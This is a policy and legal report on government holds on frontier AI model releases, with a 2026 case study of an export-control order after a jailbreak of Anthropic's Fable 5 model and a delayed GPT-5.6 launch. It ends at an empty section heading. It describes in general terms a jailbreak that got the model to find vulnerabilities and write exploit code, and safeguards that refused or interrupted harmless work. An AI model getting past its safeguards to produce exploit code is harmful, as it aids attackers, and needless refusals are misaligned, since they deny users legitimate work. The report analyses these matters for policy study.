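# Government holds on releasing frontier AI models, and lessons from drug trials, foreign investment and aviation

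## What a deployment hold is and the questions to ask of one

A deployment hold is a government order or request that a developer delay releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or withdraw one already in use, until the developer has resolved stated concerns. Holds matter mainly for frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models. Regulators in other fields have used comparable powers for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial, a committee of federal agencies can hold up a foreign purchase of an American company, and aviation authorities can ground an aircraft type.

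There is much less precedent for holds on AI models. The subject became urgent in the United States on June 12, 2026, when a Commerce Department letter, sent without warning, led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the episode. Congress is now considering bills that would create an explicit power to hold a model.

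### What counts as a hold

A hold may come before or after a model's release. It may stop all use of the model, or it may be a partial hold, which stops only some uses or users. It can also be an informal request rather than a formal order. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with the government approving access customer by customer. A request works as a hold when the company has reason to expect an order or some other penalty if it refuses. Without that threat, the company is choosing to wait and can stop waiting whenever it likes. Outsiders may struggle to tell a hold from a voluntary delay, since both look like a late launch.

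A standing license requirement forbids an act until the government permits it. It differs from a hold in what happens when the government does nothing. Under a license requirement, the model stays off the market, and the developer has to make the case for release. Without one, the developer can release the model unless an agency acts to stop it. The two can overlap, because an agency can impose a license requirement on a single company and so produce a hold. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), critics said the export controls on Anthropic's models amounted to licensing, less than two weeks after an executive order had explicitly barred mandatory government licensing.

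Recalls and fines are easier to distinguish from a hold. A recall applies to goods that buyers already have, and usually ends in a repair, a refund or destruction. Most commercial frontier models stay on servers that the developer controls, so customers have nothing to send back. The developer switches off access, and can restore access to the same model if the concern proves unfounded. A fine punishes past conduct and leaves the product on sale. But the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA), the 1946 US statute on how federal agencies must act, classes prohibitions, fines, seizures and license suspensions as "sanctions", and requires legal authority for all of them.

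### The thresholds a model crosses

A model is deployed in several steps, although the term "pre-deployment" suggests that it happens on a single day. A hold on one step may not stop the others.

Companies usually use a model internally before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, once it is doing real work there. The internal version can be riskier than the public one, because companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read proprietary code, change experimental code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate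 AI research, with little outside oversight. A hold that covers only release would therefore leave a company free to use the held model to build its successor.

Whether a law reaches internal use depends on how it defines "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases the word could cover more than public or commercial release. The American texts that Kwon and Casper examined are narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, define deployment as making a model available to a third party, though both also require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A federal bill of the same year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines it as release or access "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on non-compliant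 deployment would not apply to a model that never leaves the company. The European Union's AI Act is broader, since "putting into service" includes supply for a provider's own use. Even under a broad definition, it can be unclear when deployment begins, because a model can move gradually from experiment into daily reliance without anyone deciding to deploy it.

The next stage is access for selected partners, which is where the government's request kept GPT-5.6. The developer knows who these users are, can log what they do, and can cut them off one at a time. Public access through the company's servers brings in far more people, most of them strangers to the developer, but the model stays on those servers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* describes what crosses a border in this case as "access to capability rather than possession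 of technology". An order to the developer can still end that access within hours.

Publishing the model weights is the only threshold that a developer cannot reverse. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Once people have downloaded them, an order to the developer can stop further downloads from its own site but cannot affect the copies already made. A hold therefore has to come before publication to be of much use.

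### Where an agency's power comes from

A US agency has no general power to stop things that worry it. It acts under a statute in which Congress gives it a defined job, either by making rules or by issuing orders. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), in the National Archives text, allows an agency to impose a sanction or issue a substantive rule or order only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". An executive order is the president's instruction to federal officials. It too must rest on a statute or on the Constitution, and it does not fill a gap in the statutes.

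The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) describes rule making as essentially legislative because it governs future conduct and depends more on policy than on disputed facts. An agency issues an order through adjudication, which settles the rights or liabilities of a particular party, often after an accusation and with the facts in dispute. The public can normally comment on a proposed rule. In adjudications that require a formal hearing, the officials who investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide it.

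A requirement that every developer wait thirty days before a release would normally be a rule, and an instruction to one company about one model would normally be an order. An order is quicker and can fit the facts of the case, but a competitor with an equally capable model may not be covered, and nobody outside the dispute gets a say. An action that applies to only one company can still be a rule. The Department of Justice manual, for example, classifies setting future rates for a single named utility as rule making. A hold on one model is hard to classify because it names one company, yet it may accuse that company of nothing and rest on a forecast of what other people will do with the model.

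The APA protects license holders in a way that may not help an AI developer. Before an agency suspends or withdraws a license, it must generally give the holder written notice of the facts behind the action and a chance to show or achieve compliance, unless the holder acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. On the plain wording, this doesn't cover a developer that needed no license to release its model, so its right to notice would have to come from the statute that authorizes the hold or from the Constitution.

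### Due process and the *Mathews* factors

The constitutional source is procedural due process, the right to notice and a fair chance to respond when government takes away a protected interest in liberty or property. Its leading modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had decided from medical reports that Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his federal benefits stopped. He could respond in writing beforehand, but would get a full hearing only afterwards, and the whole process could take more than a year. The Court held that this was enough because Eldridge would receive back pay if he won and written medical reports are fairly reliable evidence.

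To decide how much procedure a case requires, courts weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of more or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra procedure.

A case about a driver's license shows how the weighing works. In May 1976, police in Massachusetts arrested Donald Montrym for drunk driving after a collision. He refused a breath test, spoke to his lawyer, and asked to take the test about twenty minutes after refusing, but the police declined. State law required a 90-day suspension for any refusal, so Montrym lost his license even though a court had already dismissed the drunk-driving charge. He argued that the state owed him a hearing before suspending it.

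The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him five to four in *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979). On the first factor, the majority accepted that the state could never fully compensate a driver for a wrongful suspension, but this suspension lasted at most 90 days, and a driver could ask for a hearing at a local office the same day he gave up his license. On the second, the facts were simple, and a trained officer had witnessed them and sworn to them. On the third, the state had a strong interest in safe roads, and a right to a prior hearing would have encouraged drivers to refuse the test and delay their suspensions. Lawyers call it summary action when the government acts first and holds the hearing later because delay would be dangerous. The majority compared the suspension to seizing mislabeled drugs or destroying spoiled food.

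Justice Potter Stewart, in dissent, disputed that there was an emergency. He wrote that the state was punishing a refusal to cooperate, not removing proven drunk drivers from the road. Montrym also contested the facts, saying nobody had warned him of the penalty. A later hearing could shorten a suspension but not undo the days already lost. That last point has some force for any temporary hold, which can end before anyone establishes that it was wrong.

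### Six questions

Holds in quite different fields become comparable once one asks the same things of each.

1. Who may order the hold? Technical staff, a cabinet secretary, a president and a judge may read the same evidence differently, and the statute may empower only one of them.
2. On what finding? The law may demand proof of a specific defect or accept a reasonable suspicion of harm. In Montrym's case the trigger was a fact that two officers had witnessed. A forecast of misuse is much harder to check.
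3. With what notice and reasons? A developer that knows what the concern is can fix it or rebut it.
4. For how long? The Court treats the possible length of a wrongful deprivation as important in its own right. A hold with an end date makes the government justify an extension, whereas an open-ended one leaves the developer to argue its way out.
5. On what lifting conditions? These are what someone must show or do before the hold ends. If the order does not state them, the developer has no target to work toward and officials can keep adding demands.
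6. Under whose review? An appeal may go to a more senior official, an outside panel or a court. Speed matters as much as independence, because a ruling is worth little if a newer model has already replaced the one on hold.

### The two errors

Any government that can hold a model's release may wrongly block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. Drug regulators face the same two errors. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* (2023) describes them as refusing a new drug that is better than its comparator because the data are too immature to prove it, and approving one that is worse.

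How much evidence should justify a hold depends on how much damage each kind of error would do. Let p be the probability officials assign to a model being dangerous, D the harm from passing a dangerous model, and S the loss from stopping a safe one. If a hold would prevent the harm entirely, it is expected to do less damage than a release when p × D > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + D). If the harm is nine times the loss, a hold makes sense above a 10 percent probability of danger; if it is ninety-nine times the loss, above 1 percent. The loss grows with every week the hold lasts, so evidence that justifies two weeks may not justify six months. Nobody can estimate D for a frontier model with much confidence, so the formula is more useful for seeing whether a consideration raises or lowers the threshold than for calculating the threshold itself.

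In medicine, the harm from delay sometimes outweighs the benefit of more testing. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 opinion piece, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that a US requirement to prove efficacy slowed new drugs without measurably improving safety. For pancreatic cancer, it contrasts the standard 2.5 percent statistical threshold with an optimum of roughly 24 to 28 percent when the harm from delay is counted. The piece is advocacy, and it relies on the case of patients who have little to lose and accept the risk themselves. A model that helps intruders break into computer systems would harm people who never chose to use it, which is a reason for more caution than in the cancer example.

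The two errors also put different pressures on officials. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen empirical studies in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. One of them, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, found that media coverage and wealthy patient groups shortened FDA reviews. He interpreted the agency as weighing the political damage from delay against the damage a bad approval would do to its reputation. The fifteen studies' findings were mixed overall, and most measured the speed of the agency's decisions, which is weak evidence of their quality. Still, officials seem likely to face similar pressures with AI. If they release a dangerous model, the harm it does may expose the mistake. If they hold a safe one, there is no such evidence, only complaints from a well-funded company about lost sales.

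Procedure affects the balance because it determines who bears the doubt. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), on confining mentally ill people judged dangerous, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error" between the two sides. Because of what the individual stood to lose, the Court required more than a bare balance of probabilities. It did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric prediction is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that standard. Officials who must judge a model's danger from expert readings of incomplete tests face a similar difficulty. Requiring stronger proof for a hold will spare more safe models but also increase the number of dangerous ones released.

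Better evidence, such as independent testing or a hearing at which the developer answers the concern, can reduce both mistaken holds and mistaken releases. But gathering it takes time. The developer bears the risk during that time if the hold comes before the hearing, and the public bears it if the hearing comes first and the model is already in use or the developer is free to release it. A mistaken release is partly correctable when the model runs on the company's own servers, because the government can still order access shut off. If the weights are about to be made public, they could be released before the hearing, when a hold would be too late.

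## The 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. The order covered two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and came three days after their release. It kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days. Officials and the company gave incompatible accounts of the danger, and a customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

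### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defensive cybersecurity. Bypassing Fable's safeguards could therefore, at worst, give any customer the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for vetted organizations.

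The government had seen Fable before the public did. Anthropic wrote that it had worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that the government also approved the release, but its only source for this claim is an anonymous person close to the company.

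Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, published in the newsletter keepingpacenews, Amazon passed the finding to senior administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11.

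Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday. Most of what outsiders know about those conversations comes from the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", who said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued his case but persuaded no one. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

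At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a license to export or transfer either model to any country, or to give any foreign person access to it, including foreign nationals living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement.

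Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented the customer who sued, and Anthropic has said only that the order took effect immediately. A few more hours would hardly have helped, because the company had no reliable way to tell who was foreign. Customers of a cloud service register with an email address, and nobody had asked them for their citizenship. R Street, a think tank critical of the order, points out that a user can disguise a location with a commercial VPN, and that a location check would not identify a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

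The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, so the hold was total in practice. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic later amended its privacy policy to allow it to collect nationality and citizenship data. If the company does collect it, American users might keep their access under a similar order, but everyone would have to go through identity checks.

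### Two accounts of the danger

Part of the officials' case is that the warning came from Amazon, which had financial reasons to keep quiet because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Sacks called the source a highly credible partner of both sides and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's own description of the underlying model, Mythos 5, supports some of this concern. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain it.

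Officials also objected to the company's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust and led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Their argument doesn't require certainty about how far the bypass went, because Fable was open to the public and someone hostile could find the same technique while the dispute continued.

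Anthropic responded on the night of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a specific behavior. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. It also said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic added that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

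Anthropic tested that comparison over the next two weeks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company says it had set Fable's safeguards to refuse many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique bypassed only the refusals within that margin.

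About 80 cybersecurity executives and researchers backed Anthropic in an open letter. Newsday reported that they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good", and warned against taking the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

The retests are the best public evidence on either side. They are a good answer to what Amazon's researchers showed, because if a small, older model can produce the same exploit code, withdrawing Fable did not keep that code from anyone. The retests are weaker evidence about what else a more persistent user might have obtained with the technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the company ran those tests itself and had a large stake in the result. Its first statement, on June 12, also described minor vulnerabilities without mentioning exploit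 code, which the company acknowledged on June 30.

The officials' case has a larger gap, because the administration described the matter in strong terms but offered no test results that outsiders could check. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of the researchers' view, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw. Even so, it fits poorly with the description of a consumer product that had become a cyber weapon.

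The two accounts barely overlap on the alleged refusal, since Anthropic did not address the request to fix or withdraw the model in either statement. The company went on to build a fix within two and a half weeks. It may have declined to start on one that Friday, or it may have declined only to take the model down in the meantime. The charge of recklessness is much stronger in the first case. In a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick when the department had first raised its concern, whether it had sought a voluntary pause, and whether it had given the company the facts and a chance to respond.

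They also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities. Some observers suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A less hostile explanation is that Fable's underlying model was stronger than its rivals, so a bypass of its safeguards could do more harm than the same bypass on another model. Officials never published a criterion for deciding which explanation is right.

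### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff immediately began speaking to officials almost daily, and met them at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

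Mythos, the more dangerous model, therefore came back first. This makes sense because the Mythos partners were known and vetted, while Fable's safety depended on the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. Many of the partners were also using Mythos to defend critical systems, so keeping it from them created a security risk.

For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks harmful requests or answers. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also interrupts more harmless coding work than before, and sends the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Legitimate users thus face lasting disruption from the fix for a problem that Anthropic considers minor.

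On June 30 Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's lawyers list three commitments that he recorded in his letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company's own announcement is more specific. It promised:

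- early access for government testers to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with government and competitors toward a shared, voluntary security standard.

Little in Anthropic's promises concerns the flaw that Amazon found. Anthropic says some of them continue nearly two-year-old testing arrangements, and the company had already wanted rules for the whole industry. Still, it made the promises while its newest product was offline and after it had filed confidentially for a public share offering. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers, who were arguing a client's grievance,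 complain that he set no criteria for reimposing it and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

Lutnick announced the outcome in a post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which said the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required that approval. The controls on Mythos had also ended, but Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access for its other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Part of the hold seems to have continued after the order ended, as an understanding between the two sides.

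The episode also showed that developers and officials had no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's retests, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, so Anthropic has an interest in the scale's design. But officials using such a scale would at least have to say which kind of danger they think they have found.

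### The legal basis, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, normally works from published lists of restricted goods, countries and buyers. It can also send an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that a particular transaction now requires a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce usually sends these letters to makers of chips or chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China, often ahead of a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was also an "is informed" letter, but it covered every foreign person in the world.

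Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section's example of such a control is informing a person that a license is required, so Commerce could impose one by letter. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power.

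It is harder to say whether Commerce had properly identified these models as an emerging technology. The four House members read the statute as requiring interagency consultation and public notice first, and asked Lutnick on what basis he could skip those steps. In July the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports his reasoning that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review export license applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before sending an "is informed" letter. That explains how BIS generally handles such letters, but not whether section 4817 requires something more before an emerging technology is controlled.

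The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with a "military-intelligence end user", or in a military-intelligence use, in listed countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters, which had a copy of the same letter, reported that he cited this risk. The two reports are compatible because Lutnick named the legal category but left out the facts that would put the models in it.

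Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reputed hacking ability gives the concern some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for turning a rule about listed countries into a license requirement for all foreigners everywhere. The best defense of that breadth is that a list of blocked countries would miss a Chinese agency that signed up through a front company in a friendly country. But the agency could also use an American front company, and the order left Americans free to query the models and pass on the answers.

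Commerce could also restrict the models only if export law covered them. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Model weights are the part of a model most likely to qualify. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 would have controlled some weights, but the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Lutnick's letter instead covered the models themselves, and he did not say which items they provide the required information for.

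Even if Commerce is right about all of this, the order can't apply to ordinary customers unless using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rule probably covers foreign employees who handle Anthropic's weights, but customers receive only answers to their prompts.

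Several facts weigh against Commerce's position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely, with no transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote, and companies have relied on them for years. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items but had not become law by the time of the order. There would be little need for the bill if BIS already had that power, although one chamber's vote is weak evidence of what the existing statute means.

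Commerce has two replies. The first is distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so access could, over time, amount to a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule in the same regulations excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either.

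Rozenshtein raises the other reply, which is about the model's output. An answer that contains the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology, and the user plainly receives it. This seems to be the government's better argument. BIS gave its advisory opinions before any cloud software could write exploit code on request, and an agency may revise its reading of a rule. But Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards let such answers through often enough to matter, which is the factual question the two sides dispute.

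The case for the order is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who have access to the weights. Rozenshtein notes that the company may have needed some of them to repair the flaw. The case is weak for ordinary customers, who were nearly everyone affected.

### The lawsuit and the limits on review

Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act largely prevents a company from challenging the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for asking a court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary. The section exempts most of what Commerce does under the Export Control Reform Act from the procedural act's rules on rulemaking and adjudication, and from its chapter on judicial review. A company can still claim that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, but courts review the first claim much more narrowly than they would under the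 procedural act. They ask whether the agency plainly exceeded its authority, so showing that it had a weak factual case for using that authority may not be enough.

Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5, and on June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction. Its main claim was that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

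Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit was only a week old when Lutnick lifted the controls, and it produced no ruling on whether remote use is an export. Future holds may well end the same way. The developer knows the facts best, but it needs the government's goodwill for its next release and can usually get its product back faster by negotiating. A customer has more reason to sue, but loses that reason as soon as the model returns.

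Kessler gave no sign in July that BIS regarded the order as a one-off. A congressman asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to cooperate with the voluntary review that the president had set up by executive order on June 2. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also denied that the order had rested on a phone call, and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, whose researchers, by Anthropic's account, thought highly of the original safeguards.

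### The six questions applied

1. *Who may order the hold?* The Commerce Secretary did, using powers that BIS administers. He needed no other department's signature, on Kessler's account.
2. *On what finding?* He cited an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The law did not make him publish evidence, or explain why weaker models that could do the same things remained on sale.
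3. *With what notice and reasons?* Anthropic had some hours of telephone calls and then a letter that took effect on receipt. Officials described their evidence orally.
4. *For how long?* There was no limit. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the requirement would stand until BIS revised or rescinded it. It lasted 18 days because the two sides reached terms.
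5. *On what lifting conditions?* Lutnick explained how to apply for a license through the bureau's online portal, but set no test for ending the requirement. Six days into the hold, members of Congress were still asking what the criteria were and who would decide. The actual conditions came out of private talks.
6. *Under whose review?* No outside panel or senior official had the job of hearing an appeal, and the courts could offer only the narrow review described above.

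The order came after release but could still work because the models ran on Anthropic's own servers. The company had to withdraw Fable from a public that had begun to rely on it, and businesses such as Legion lost a product they had paid for. A hold before June 9 would have avoided this, but it is doubtful that one was possible, since the government had already helped test the safeguards and Amazon reported its technique only after the launch. Outsiders will keep finding flaws after release, however good the earlier testing, so a power to hold models only before launch would have been no use in this case.

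## Voluntary federal review before release and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order carries no penalties and explicitly does not require a license. But within a month, OpenAI was keeping GPT-5.6 from the public at the White House's request. By August the administration had finished its review rules but refused to publish them.

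### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The review is about hacking ability. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The benchmark doesn't cover biology or chemistry, so a model that was weak at hacking but very good at helping to design pathogens would fall outside the scheme.

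The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "trusted partners", which it can select with officials. These partners receive the model early, mainly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, so the public may wait much longer than a month after officials first see it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, describes the final 30-day window as a reduction from 90 days and "a minor win for the tech industry".

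Trump did not mention CAISI in the order, although it is the government's main unit for testing AI. According to Gizmodo, CAISI evaluates models before release in cooperation with their developers and publishes information about their capabilities, but the White House issued a directive in June curbing the unit. In May the Commerce Department had announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The order gives the formal decision on which models are covered to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to CAISI. The NSA can compare a model with secret intelligence about foreign hackers, but it can't easily show outsiders how it reached its conclusion.

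Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reported. Section 3(c) of the order rejects that idea by providing that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not ban licensing altogether, because section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The June 12 order against Anthropic rested on export-control law, so it did not breach section 3(c), although it fit the policy badly.

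### The request to OpenAI

On Wednesday, June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, The Information reported. The request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office, before the voluntary framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

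Accounts differ on how much control officials had. In a memo to employees, Altman said the government was approving access customer by customer. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20. OpenAI's public announcement on June 26, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), made a weaker claim, that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Later evidence supports the memo. In October the government listed 28 messages that officials had sent to AI companies since June 25, the day before the preview began. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the messages named trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, and that the names came from confidential customer lists. Companies apparently submitted their customers' names, and officials told them which customers could have early access.

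The hold covered three models. Sol, the strongest, fell short of "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI described the middle model, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so the restriction on Terra is harder to explain. However, OpenAI also reported that all three models had become much better at exploiting software flaws.

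CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". OpenAI released all three models to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the source's account in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing is voluntary.

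OpenAI had cooperated, but it wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks. Earlier that month, according to a report on longform.social, the company had proposed that the law require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models go public, without giving regulators the power to approve or block a release. The June process was nearly the opposite, since testing was formally voluntary but the launch waited for officials.

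### How a request gains force

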